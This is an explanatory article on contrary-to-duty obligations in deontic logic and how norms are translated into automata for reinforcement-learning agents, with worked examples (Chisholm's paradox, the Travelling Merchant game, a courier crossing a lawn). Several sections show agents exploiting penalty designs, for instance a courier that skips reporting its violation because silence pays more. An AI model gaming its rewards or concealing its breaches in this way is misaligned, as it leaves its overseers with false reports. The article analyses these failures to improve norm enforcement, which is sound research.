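# What a learning agent should do after it violates a norm: contrary-to-duty and reparational obligations in automaton-based enforcement

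## Duties that arise from a violation, and how agents learn under norms

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that comes into force when someone violates another duty. For example, a person who hurts a friend ought to apologise, and a borrower who returns library books late must pay a fine. Law and everyday morality contain many such duties, because people break rules and what they do next still matters. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over how to express these duties in logic. Computer scientists now face the same problem in practice, because they want programs that learn from experience to obey norms (legal, ethical or social rules of conduct).

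A reinforcement-learning agent tries out actions, receives rewards and punishments, and gradually settles on the behaviour that brings the most reward. To make it respect a norm, designers often translate the norm into an automaton, a simple machine with a handful of states that tracks the agent's behaviour step by step. In the usual automaton for a prohibition, the first violation moves the automaton into a trap state, which it can never leave, whatever the agent does afterwards. An agent that learns from this automaton alone therefore has no reason to limit the harm, report it or make up for it.

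### Primary, contrary-to-duty and reparational obligations

A primary obligation is the duty that applies first, such as "do not enter the dangerous area". A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when an agent violates a primary obligation. It is also reparational if fulfilling it repairs, reports or compensates for the violation. "If you break your promise, apologise" is reparational. "If you kill, kill gently" is contrary-to-duty but not reparational, because killing gently does not repair, report or compensate for the killing.

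Logicians write a conditional obligation as O(a|b), which reads "a is obligatory when b holds". A duty that always applies has the condition ⊤, which is true in every situation. A prohibition is an obligation with negated content, so "a is forbidden when b holds" becomes O(¬a|b). An agent violates O(a|b) whenever b is true and a is false. If the primary obligation is O(p|q), its contrary-to-duty obligation has the form O(r|q ∧ ¬p), whose condition, "q and not p", is true exactly when the agent violates the primary obligation.

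The "kill gently" example comes from a puzzle that the philosopher James Forrester published in 1984. Its two norms are that you ought not to kill, and that if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. Neufeld (2024) writes them as O(¬kill|⊤) and O(gentle|kill) in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*. Someone who kills brutally violates both norms, and someone who kills gently still violates the first. The first norm stays in force throughout, so the second does not permit gentle murder, as Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni point out in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

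Other duties work more like a licence to break the norm. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) distinguishes compensatory from sub-ideal contrary-to-duty obligations. Obeying a compensatory obligation makes up for breaking the primary one, so an agent may break the primary obligation as often as it likes, provided it compensates each time. Many legal rules about compensation have this structure. A sub-ideal obligation only keeps a bad situation from getting worse, so the agent should break the primary obligation only when it has no choice.

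The formula O(r|q ∧ ¬p) is the same under both readings, so readers cannot tell from it which one its author intended. Reparational duties can also be read either way. Few people, for example, think that being ready to apologise entitles them to break promises. An agent's designer has to specify the intended reading elsewhere, for instance in the size of the penalties, and a learning agent will exploit a wrong choice.

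### Chisholm's four sentences

The case that made contrary-to-duty obligations famous is older than Forrester's. Roderick Chisholm published it in 1963, and it consists of four sentences about a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

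The four sentences describe a possible situation, and none of them follows from the other three. A good formal language should preserve both properties, but standard deontic logic cannot.

Standard deontic logic adds an operator O, read "it ought to be that", and three principles to propositional logic. First, if O(p → q) and Op, then Oq. Second, if Op, then not O¬p, which rules out contradictory duties. Third, every provable statement is obligatory. The arrow is the material conditional, so p → q is false only when p is true and q is false.

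Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". The logic has two ways to write a conditional duty, with the O outside the conditional or inside it. Sentences 2 and 3 can each take either form, which makes four combinations. Sentence 1 is always Og and sentence 4 is always ¬g.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Sentences 1 and 2 give Ot, sentences 3 and 4 give O¬t: a contradiction |
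| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1, so it adds nothing |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4, so it adds nothing |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both conditional sentences add nothing |

The redundant versions are no better than the contradictory one. In the second row, sentence 3 follows from Og only because a material conditional is true whenever its first part is false. For the same reason, Og also implies O(¬g → t), "it ought to be that if Jones stays at home, he tells them he is coming". Since Og implies both sentence 3 and its opposite, sentence 3 gives Jones no guidance on whether to tell them if he stays at home.

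Dropping the principle against contradictory duties does not rescue the first row, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. Two opposite duties still follow from the remaining logic, although the English sentences contain no dilemma, and one such pair implies that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. In a parallel case about a broken promise, it also follows that you ought to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it, a result known as the pragmatic oddity.

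According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, almost everyone in the field now accepts Chisholm's conclusion that no combination of O with a material conditional captures sentence 3. One common response is to treat O(a|b) as a basic expression. Bengt Hansson's influential 1969 reading ranks all possible situations from best to worst and counts O(a|b) as true if a holds in all the best situations among those where b holds. In the best situations overall, Jones goes and tells. In the best of those where he stays at home, he does not tell. Both statements can be true together, and neither implies the other. Likewise, in Forrester's case, the best situations contain no killing, and in the best of those that do contain one, the killing is gentle.

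This leaves open whether we can infer from O(a|b) and the truth of b that a is an unconditional duty. Logicians call this inference factual detachment. A rival principle, deontic detachment, lets us infer "a ought to be" from "b ought to be" and O(a|b). Accepting both without limits brings the contradiction back, since Jones ought to tell by deontic detachment and ought not to tell by factual detachment.

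Forrester's case shows what is wrong with unlimited factual detachment. Even if Doe will kill his mother next week, it seems absurd to conclude that he now has a duty to kill her gently, because he can still refrain. Many who reject unlimited detachment therefore accept a restricted version, in which the duty follows only once b is settled, meaning that nobody can change it.

This restriction limits a learning agent little, because the agent acts in steps and at each step its past actions are settled. Once it is in the forbidden area, it cannot undo having entered, so the duty for that case applies. If it only expects to enter, it can still turn back, and its primary obligation applies instead.

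### Limiting a breach and repairing one

José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed in 2002 to treat contrary-to-duty obligations by distinguishing ideal obligations from actual ones. On their account, Chisholm's man has an ideal duty to tell and an actual duty not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that the two duties differ only in when they are in force. This objection is persuasive when the violation and the response happen on different days, but less so in Forrester's case, where they happen at the same time.

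"Kill gently" limits a violation while it is happening, so an agent that can observe its present situation can obey it. A duty to apologise depends on an earlier event. In the encyclopedia's example, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you meet this friend every Saturday in any case. On Saturday you ought to apologise if you failed to turn up on Friday, and you ought not to if you did turn up. Saturday's meeting may look the same either way, in which case an agent that chooses its action from what it observes that day has to do the same thing in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

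An agent with a duty to repair a past breach therefore needs some record of it. Sometimes the visible damage is enough, as when a broken window stays broken and the agent can see it. Often nothing visible remains, so the agent or the system around it has to store the fact that a violation occurred. It also has to store whether the agent has since made amends, because otherwise the agent will keep repeating them.

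### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

The standard description of the agent's world has no such memory. It is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of the following parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in;
- for each state s, a set A(s) of actions the agent can take there;
- a probability Pr(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), a number that the agent receives for taking action a in state s.

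A labelled MDP also has a function L that labels each state with simple statements that are true there, such as "at_danger" for a cell where bandits wait. Some versions label pairs of states and actions, so the labels can record what the agent does as well as where it is. "Markov" means that the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

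A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows the policy:

V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …]

Here E is the average over all possible random outcomes, R₀ is the immediate reward, R₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead is worth 7.29 now. Penalties are discounted in the same way, so one that arrives long after the act deters less than an immediate one of equal size. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state.

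Usually the agent does not know the probabilities in advance and has to learn by trial. The most common method in this line of research is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state and action, its current estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. Each time it takes action a in state s and lands in state s′, it corrects one entry:

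Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the old estimate towards the new one. Suppose the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the new state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10, so the entry moves halfway there, from 2 to 6. Such updates spread the effect of a reward backwards through the table, from the state where the agent earns it to the states that lead there.

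During training, the agent usually picks the action with the highest entry but sometimes picks one at random, because otherwise it might never discover a better action. After training, it always picks the action with the highest entry.

The apology does not fit this scheme as it stands, because Saturday is one state, with one row in the table, whatever happened on Friday. A reward that depends only on state and action therefore cannot make the agent apologise after a breach and stay silent otherwise.

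### Temporal formulas, automata and the extended MDP

To refer to the past, designers need a language for whole courses of events. LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces, is such a language. A trace is the sequence of labels that the agent's run produces from its first step to its last. An LTLf formula combines labels with "not", "and" and "or" and with temporal operators:

| Formula | Name | True at a step if |
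|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | there is a next step and φ is true there |
| ◇φ | eventually | φ is true at this step or some later one |
| □φ | always | φ is true at this step and all later ones |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |
| φ R ψ | release | ψ is true up to and including the step where φ becomes true, or to the end if φ never does |

An obligation O(a|b) corresponds to the formula □(b → a), a compliance specification that is true of exactly the runs that obey the obligation. Its negation, ◇(b ∧ ¬a), is a violation specification and becomes true when the agent breaks the obligation. These formulas sort runs into those that obey and those that do not. They do not express that anything ought to happen, and the designer attaches the consequences.

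Deadlines fit in as well, which is useful for repairs. In 2025 Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, gave a general pattern for duties to achieve something before a deadline. Applied to the broken promise, the pattern yields this violation specification:

◇(broken ∧ (¬apologise U deadline))

It is true if you break the promise at some point and then do not apologise before the deadline. It stays false if you apologise in time, or if the run ends before the deadline, when the duty is still open.

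For every LTLf formula there is a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. The automaton has a finite set of states, including one starting state and some accepting states. At each step it reads the current labels, and a fixed table determines its next state from the present state and those labels. It accepts a run if it is in an accepting state when the run ends.

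Three states, "clear", "apology owed" and "too late", are enough for the apology if the breach, the apology and the deadline fall on different steps. The automaton starts in "clear" and moves to "apology owed" when it reads "broken". This second state records the breach, which is the information that was missing on Saturday. From there, "apologise" takes the automaton back to "clear", and "deadline" takes it to "too late", the only accepting state. Acceptance here means that a violation has occurred, because the automaton recognises a violation specification.

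The extended MDP lets the agent use the automaton by adding its current state to each state of the original MDP. The combined state is (q, s), where q is the automaton's state and s is the original state. With several norms there are several automata, and the combined state is (q₁, …, q_N, s). The available actions are those of s. When the agent acts, the environment moves from s to s′ with the same probability as before, and each automaton reads the labels and changes state according to its transition table.

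Saturday is now two states, (clear, Saturday) and (apology owed, Saturday). Each has its own row in the Q-table and can have its own rewards, so the agent can learn to apologise in one and keep silent in the other. Nothing else changes for the agent, and ordinary Q-learning works without modification. Neufeld and colleagues note that a policy that is optimal in an extended MDP of this kind is also optimal for the original task with rewards that depend on history. Adding norms enlarges the table, because the numbers of states multiply. Ten norms with three-state automata could in the worst case enlarge it by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, although many combinations never occur in practice.

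### The Travelling Merchant

Much of the work on agents and contrary-to-duty obligations uses one small computer game as its test case, which Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien introduced in 2022. The agent is a merchant who crosses a forest, laid out as a grid of cells, to reach a market. Some cells contain trees or rocks, from which the merchant can extract wood or ore and then pick it up. It earns a reward for each extraction, another for each item it picks up, and more at the end for what it delivers to the market. It can move in four directions, fight, extract resources, pick up items and unload them. It may not step back into the cell it has just left, which forces it onwards.

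Bandits attack the merchant in certain dangerous cells. The merchant can end the attack by fighting them or by handing over everything it carries. It can also try to escape, but this always fails in the version used for the experiments. Without any norms, the best policy is to collect as much as possible, walk through two dangerous areas and fight in both.

The "pacifist" norms forbid this:

- The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas: O(¬at_danger|⊤).
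- If it is in a dangerous area and bandits attack, it must negotiate: O(negotiate|at_danger ∧ attacked).
- Unloading its goods during an attack counts as negotiating.

The first norm is the primary obligation and the second is contrary-to-duty. The third imposes no duty but connects the word "negotiate" to something the merchant can do. The duty to negotiate limits a breach in progress. The state where it applies carries both labels, "at_danger" and "attacked", so the merchant needs no memory to obey it. In this respect the game is easier than the broken promise. A norm that required the merchant to report at the market every dangerous area it had entered would need an automaton.

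The game's map still makes it a hard test. The merchant must cross the first dangerous area to reach the market. It can go around the second, but the route through it yields more reward. Neufeld's dissertation notes that the norms allow both the compensatory and the sub-ideal reading. It concentrates on the sub-ideal one, under which the merchant should enter a dangerous area only if it must.

The correct behaviour is therefore for the merchant to collect ore in the north-western corner, enter the first dangerous area because there is no other way, and unload the ore when the bandits attack. It then continues east, gathers wood along the way, goes round the second dangerous area and arrives at the market. Collecting the ore is worthwhile even though the merchant will soon lose it, because it earns rewards for extracting and picking up goods as well as for delivering them.

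A merchant can fail this test in two ways. If it fights in the first area, it ignores the contrary-to-duty obligation. If it enters the second area and hands over its goods there too, it obeys that obligation both times, but it treats the handover as permission to enter and breaks the primary obligation when it could have gone around the area.

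## Why the usual automaton gives no guidance after a violation

Suppose a designer wants an agent to obey the obligation O(a|b) and translates it into an automaton in the usual way. The compliance specification is □(b → a), "always, if b then a", and its automaton needs only two states:

| Current state | Labels at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| intact | b is false, or a is true | intact |
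| intact | b is true and a is false | violated |
| violated | any | violated |

The automaton starts in the accepting state "intact". At the first step where b is true and a is false, it moves to the rejecting state "violated" and stays there until the run ends, which makes "violated" a trap state.

The trap follows from the word "always", so a better translation could not avoid it. One bad step makes the formula false for the whole run, whatever the agent does later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety specification as one where every run that breaks it has an initial part whose every continuation also breaks it. Since all these continuations fail, one state can represent them all. The automaton therefore treats an agent that apologises after its breach the same as one that repeats the breach ten times. A designer could split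 "violated" into several states to tell these agents apart, but all the new states would still be rejecting, and none would lead back to "intact".

The automaton for the violation specification ◇(b ∧ ¬a) has the same states and transitions, but the accepting and non-accepting states are swapped, so the trap state is accepting.

Tasks with several stages also produce traps. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes a robot that must visit region c and also a or b, but must not enter a or b before c. If the robot enters either one too early, the automaton moves to a trap state, from which no path leads to the accepting state. The robot could still accomplish most of the task by going to c and then returning to a, but the automaton would stay in the trap state.

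A trap state is useful in software verification. In a survey for the Journal of Applied Logics' special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe how engineers monitor running programs. The monitor reports "satisfied" if every continuation of the run would satisfy the required property, "violated" if none would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The monitor can stop once it has reported "violated", but an agent that has violated a norm still has to choose its next action.

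Building these automata into agents is nevertheless still standard. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) turns a temporal formula into an automaton and combines the automaton's states with the agent's in a product MDP (another name for the extended MDP). *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) lists several uses for temporal formulas in reinforcement learning, including rewarding the agent, adding to its state and blocking unsafe actions. A trap state makes each of these uses ineffective after a breach.

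### The agent in the trap state

Some methods train the agent to satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) does this by giving a positive reward when the automaton reaches accepting states that the run still has to visit, and zero reward otherwise. The paper notes that once the automaton enters a non-accepting sink, its term for a rejecting trap, the probability of satisfying the formula is zero under any policy. Before a breach, this helps the agent learn which labels lead to the sink and avoid them. After a breach, every action has value zero, so the agent may as well choose at random. If the formula also contains the agent's task, as in "never cross the lawn, and eventually deliver the parcel", an agent that has crossed the lawn no longer has any reason to deliver the parcel.

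A shield is a program that restricts the agent's choice of actions. Alshiekh and colleagues compute it in advance by solving a game between the agent's system and its environment. The system loses if the automaton ever leaves its safe states, and the winning region consists of all states from which the system can avoid losing for ever. One version of the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step, and another lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe. A shield has to intervene early enough to prevent a violation. For example, if a car is heading towards a cliff, the shield has to slow it down long before it reaches the edge.

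No action leads from the trap state back into the winning region, so the shield has no safe action to substitute for an unsafe one. The agent never reaches the trap state if the shield's model of the environment is correct and the agent starts in the winning region. But the model may be wrong, or the agent may start in a state from which it cannot be sure of avoiding a violation. Neufeld and colleagues' 2022 paper describes other shields, which estimate how likely each action is to lead to a violation and block the risky ones. After a violation this probability is 1 for every action, so the estimates cannot distinguish a good response from a bad one.

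A reward machine is an automaton whose transitions give rewards. If a designer derives it from the formula, so that the reward depends only on whether the automaton is in an accepting state, it gives the same reward at every step in the trap state, whatever the agent does. This constant reward does not change which action is best at that step, so the best action depends on the agent's other rewards. The constant reward can still affect how long a run is best for the agent, since a longer run collects it more times. This matters for repairs because they take time.

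### The courier and the lawn

Consider a courier that has to deliver a parcel. It earns 10 on delivery, which ends the run, and anything it receives at step k counts 0.9^k times its face value. A norm forbids it to cross a certain lawn. If it crosses the lawn anyway, it must report this, which takes one step. It has three plans:

| Plan | Delivery | Value of the delivery | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
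| Take the long route | step 6 | 10 · 0.9⁶ = 5.31 | none |
| Cross the lawn at step 1, do not report | step 2 | 10 · 0.9² = 8.10 | crossing and not reporting |
| Cross the lawn at step 1, report at step 2 | step 3 | 10 · 0.9³ = 7.29 | crossing |

Without norms, the courier crosses the lawn and does not report. If the designer intends the sub-ideal reading, the courier should take the long route whenever it is open, and should cross the lawn and report if the long route is closed and the parcel has to arrive.

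Suppose the designer uses the two-state automaton for "never cross the lawn" and fines the courier an amount f when the automaton enters the trap state. A large enough fine makes the courier take the long route. If the long route is closed, however, the courier incurs the fine at step 1 under both remaining plans, which are worth 8.10 − 0.9f without a report and 7.29 − 0.9f with one. Not reporting is worth 0.81 more for every value of f, so the designer cannot make the courier report by raising the fine.

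The result is worse if the designer imposes a penalty c for each step that the violation automaton spends in its accepting trap after the breach. The silent courier incurs the penalty once, at step 2, and loses 0.81c. The courier that reports is still on its way at step 3, so it loses a further 0.729c. Reporting now leaves it worse off by 0.81 + 0.729c in total, which is 1.54 when c = 1 and 8.10 when c = 10. A harsher penalty therefore increases what the courier gains by finishing quickly and not reporting.

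A trap state also removes the reason to obey the primary obligation after the first violation. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, observed this in the Travelling Merchant. The merchant cannot avoid the first dangerous area, which puts the automaton for "stay out of dangerous areas" in its trap state. The merchant would then receive the same penalty whether or not it entered the second area, so it would enter, because the route through that area earns more. Neufeld et al. reset the automaton after each violation to prevent this.

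### Adding the repair to the formula

The courier's automaton contained nothing about reporting, so the designer might try to add that duty to the formula. The designer would then have to decide which runs the longer formula should accept. Neufeld and colleagues consider two answers. A run is fully compliant if the agent obeys every norm. It is weakly compliant if, for every norm the agent violates, the agent obeys a contrary-to-duty obligation that applies to exactly that violation. Every fully compliant run is also weakly compliant, since it has no violations.

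Take a primary obligation O(p|q) and its contrary-to-duty obligation O(r|q ∧ ¬p). The formula for full compliance is:

□(q → p) ∧ □((q ∧ ¬p) → r)

If the first half is true, there is no step at which q is true and p is false. The condition of the second half is then never met, so the second half is automatically true. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to □(q → p), the formula for the primary obligation alone.

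This holds for larger sets of norms too. A run that obeys every norm in the set also obeys every norm other than the contrary-to-duty obligation. Conversely, a run that obeys all the others obeys the primary obligation, so the contrary-to-duty obligation never comes into force and the run cannot violate it. Requiring full compliance therefore makes the contrary-to-duty obligation redundant, and the automaton for the longer formula has the same trap as before.

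Weak compliance has the opposite defect. For the same two norms, its formula is:

□((q ∧ ¬p) → r)

The formula for the contrary-to-duty obligation is equivalent to □(q → (p ∨ r)), so whenever q holds, the agent may choose freely between p and r.

In the general case, suppose the designer removes the primary obligation from a set of norms but keeps the contrary-to-duty obligation, and a run weakly complies with the remaining norms. If the contrary-to-duty obligation has no contrary-to-duty obligation of its own, nothing can make up for violating it, so the run must obey it. If the designer then restores the primary obligation, the run either obeys it or makes up for violating it by obeying the contrary-to-duty obligation, and is weakly compliant in both cases. Restoring the primary obligation therefore excludes no runs. Removing it excludes none either, provided that no other norm conflicts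 with these two or depends on them, so the primary obligation is redundant under weak compliance.

The same reasoning applies to the courier, although its repair comes one step after the breach. The formula for full compliance reduces to □¬lawn and the one for weak compliance to □(lawn → ○report). If the courier chooses its most valuable plan among those that satisfy the formula, it behaves as follows:

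| | Long route open | Long route closed |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | long route | cross and report |
| Full compliance | long route | no plan both complies and delivers |
| Weak compliance | cross and report | cross and report |

Each formula is right in one situation and wrong in the other. Combining them does not help, because every fully compliant run is also weakly compliant. "Full or weak compliance" is therefore the same as weak compliance, and "full and weak compliance" is the same as full compliance.

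The intended behaviour has three grades: not crossing is best, crossing and reporting is second best, and crossing in silence is worst. A single formula is either true or false of a run, so it must give two of these grades the same value. Neufeld's dissertation notes that this also causes trouble in a normative deadlock, where every available action violates some norm. A designer might then want the agent to violate as few norms as possible, but a formula that is false of every available run cannot rank those runs.

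In this example, a single formula can produce the right behaviour if the courier can observe whether the long route is closed. The designer can write □(lawn → (closed ∧ ○report)), which allows crossing only when the route is closed and then requires a report. Neufeld and colleagues treat permissions similarly, by writing exceptions into the conditions of a norm. But this solution turns an unavoidable violation into a permitted act, and the designer has to foresee and label every situation in which a violation is unavoidable. It also doesn't help if the courier crosses by mistake while the long route is open. The automaton then enters a trap state, and the courier again has no reason to report.

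### Both formulas in the Travelling Merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tried both kinds of formula on the merchant's pacifist norms, which require it to stay out of dangerous areas and to negotiate if bandits attack it there. They generated the formulas with an algorithm that uses a theorem prover to check, for every combination of labels, whether a state with those labels contains an obligation under these norms that the agent is not fulfilling. The algorithm then produces a formula that forbids all such states. A further step describes duties to perform an action by the change the action causes. With n labels there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the algorithm is slow, but the designer has to run it only once, before training.

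For full compliance, the algorithm returned a formula equivalent to □¬at_danger, which no longer contains the duty to negotiate, as the proof predicts. The merchant must pass through the first dangerous area to leave the area around its home, so under this formula it stays near home and never reaches the market.

For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues removed the primary obligation and ran the algorithm again. The result was equivalent to:

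□(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ ○empty))

The formula requires that whenever the merchant is in a dangerous area, it carries something now and nothing at the next step. The formula expresses handing over the goods this way because the labels in this version describe states and cannot name the action "unload". Taken literally, it also forbids the merchant from entering a dangerous area empty-handed.

Under this formula, the most profitable path leads through both dangerous areas. The merchant doesn't try to avoid the second one because the formula contains nothing against entering it.

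Neufeld and colleagues worked out these paths by hand because the shielding software they wanted to use was still under development. For each formula, they chose the most profitable path it allows. The results therefore show what the formulas permit, without the errors a learning agent might add. This helps the argument, because better training could not have prevented either failure.

### Legal compensation and gentle murder

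Whether weak compliance is a failure depends on the norm. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, gives an example that suits it much better. He invents a Privacy Act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
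3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order complies with the Act if it collects nothing. If it collects personal information and destroys it unread, Governatori calls the result weakly compliant, which means legal but less than ideal. If it keeps the information, it breaks the law. Collecting medical information breaks the law whatever else the company does.

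Here a formula that accepts both "did not collect" and "collected and destroyed" matches the law, because the Act excuses a company that destroys the information. The formula also gives a company little reason to collect the information, because a company that destroys it unread gains nothing from having collected it.

Forrester's gentle murderer is in a different position, because no legal system treats gentleness as a defence to murder, and a murderer who kills gently still gets whatever he hoped to gain. Under weak compliance he may murder as often as he likes if he does it gently. Like the murderer, the courier still gains from its violation. Crossing the lawn gives it 2.79 more than the long route, and reporting takes away only 0.81, so it ends up 1.98 ahead.

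Governatori gives a general reason why weak compliance ends up permitting violations. Many logics count something as permitted if it is true in at least one legal situation. Once a violation with compensation counts as a legal situation, the violation itself becomes permitted in some sense. This is a problem under the Privacy Act. If the company's illegal collection of personal information counts as permitted because it later destroyed the data, section 3 appears to permit the company to collect medical information as well.

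### Whether temporal logic can express norms at all

Governatori mainly wanted to question whether temporal logic is suitable for norms. He began with an obvious translation, in which "forbidden" becomes "never happens" and "permitted" becomes "eventually happens". The duty to destroy the data then becomes "if nobody ever collects personal information and somebody collects it now, the data must be destroyed". The condition contradicts itself, so the duty never comes into force. Neufeld reports a related argument that if □p means "p is obligatory", a violation makes both □p and ¬p true. Everything follows from a contradiction, including that the agent may do whatever it wants. The trap state has much the same effect in an automaton.

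Governatori then introduced an operator for compensation, which is true if the agent never violates the primary obligation or if it violates it and compensates then or later. He tested the improved translation on a company that has no court order, collects personal and medical information at the first step and destroys the personal information at the second. All the formulas come out true, because destroying the personal information satisfies the compensation operator and the ban on collecting medical information applies only if the company never collects personal information. Yet the company collected medical information illegally, and the dozen or so legal professionals Governatori consulted, including judges and law professors, all agreed that it had.

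Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the example discredits this translation and leaves temporal logic itself unharmed. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen", so a translation that equates them is bound to go wrong. They proposed to use formulas only to sort runs, and gave one for each legal status. In slightly simplified notation, these are:

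| Status | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | ◇(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ □((¬order ∧ personal) → ◇destroy) ∧ □(¬order → ¬medical) |
| Violating | ◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroy))) |

"Order" means that a court order is in force, "personal" and "medical" mean that the company collects that kind of information, and "destroy" means that it destroys the personal information. Every run satisfies exactly one of the formulas, so "weakly compliant" here excludes full compliance, unlike in Neufeld and colleagues' definition. Governatori's problem case is correctly classified as "violating" because the company collected medical information without an order.

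The formula for weak compliance sets no deadline for destroying the data, although Alechina and colleagues remark that a real law would. If the run has no fixed end, the company can always destroy the data later, so it has not definitely failed to do so at any step. "Eventually destroy" is therefore not a safety specification, and a shield of the kind Alshiekh and colleagues build cannot enforce it. A deadline solves this problem because missing it is a definite violation.

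Governatori anticipated this kind of reply. He conceded that someone could list all the acceptable runs and derive formulas from them, but he considered this useless because people would first have to work out which norms apply when and which runs violate them. By then they would have done all the legal reasoning, and they would learn nothing new by checking the runs against the formulas.

Neufeld attributes the disagreement to two ideas of what it means to represent a norm. Governatori wants the logic to state the norm itself as a rule, while Alechina and colleagues want formulas that describe the behaviour it allows. Neufeld and colleagues prove that temporal logic cannot do what Governatori asks. Suppose a formula F meant "p is obligatory when q" and were true of exactly the runs that comply with this obligation. Then ¬F would mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. Nobody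 can violate a permission, so every run complies with it, and ¬F would have to be true of every run. But at least one run complies with the obligation, so F and ¬F would both be true of that run, which is a contradiction. The proof depends on the difference between breaking a norm and not having one. The negation of □(q → p) is true of runs that break the norm, and no formula about runs expresses that the norm does not exist.

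The only option in temporal logic is therefore to describe the allowed behaviour. Governatori's objection to this is now somewhat weaker, because the algorithm that produced the merchant's formulas uses a theorem prover, rather than people, to work out which obligations apply in each situation. The prover needs the norms written as rules in a deontic logic, as Governatori would want, and the temporal formulas only record its conclusions.

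The reply by Alechina and colleagues also shows that temporal logic can distinguish a repaired breach from an unrepaired one. The usual automaton loses this distinction because its designer gives it a single formula and treats all runs that violate the formula alike. A designer who writes a separate formula for each status can attach different consequences to each. Alechina, Dastani and Logan suggest this in their Journal of Applied Logics survey, where they describe weak compliance as a small violation that would deserve a small sanction. An agent facing such sanctions would have a reason to repair its breach, provided that the repair reduces the sanction by more than the reward the agent loses by making it.

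## How an automaton can keep running after a violation

An automaton can guide an agent after a breach only if it still changes state in response to what the agent does. Designers achieve this by sending the automaton back to an earlier state, by letting the agent accept a penalty for a step that the automaton then ignores, or by adding states for when a repair is due. All three remove the trap state, which the automaton could never leave, but they record the breach differently, and a duty to repair depends on that record.

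### Sending the automaton back

Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton whenever a violation would take it into the trap. The agent incurs the norm's penalty, and the automaton moves to a different state. Which state this is depends on the kind of obligation. In the table, a is what the norm requires and b is the condition that triggers it:

| Kind | Requirement | Violation specification | State after a violation |
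|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | a at every step where b is true | ◇(b ∧ ¬a) | initial state |
| Maintenance | from b onwards, a at every step up to and including the deadline | ◇(b ∧ (¬deadline U ¬a)) | previous state |
| Achievement | after b, a at some step before the deadline | ◇(b ∧ (¬a U deadline)) | initial state |

A duty to stop at red lights is a punctual obligation. A duty to keep a door shut from the moment an alarm sounds until the all-clear is a maintenance obligation. In Neufeld and colleagues' example of an achievement obligation, the merchant must get from its home to the market before sunset.

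Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give two reasons for the reset in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. The agent should stop being penalised once it has repaired the violation, and the automaton should detect later violations of the same norm. With the reset, each new violation incurs the penalty again, so ten violations lead to a larger total penalty than one.

For a punctual obligation, the reset leaves only one state in use, so the automaton has no memory and does not enlarge the extended MDP. The penalty depends only on the current labels, which is enough to penalize the merchant as much for the second dangerous area as for the first.

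A maintenance obligation needs two states, "idle" and "in force". Suppose a robot must keep a door closed and opens it while the obligation is in force. The robot is penalized and the automaton returns to "in force", so the robot is penalized again at the next step if the door is still open. If the automaton returned to "idle" instead, a robot that had opened the door once could leave it open without further penalty.

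The rule gives the wrong result at two boundary steps. If the door is already open when the alarm sounds, the previous state is "idle", so the automaton returns to "idle" and the robot is penalized only once, however long it leaves the door open after the alarm signal has passed. If the door is open when the all-clear comes, the automaton returns to "in force" although the duty has just ended, and it stays there until another all-clear. A designer has to handle these two steps separately.

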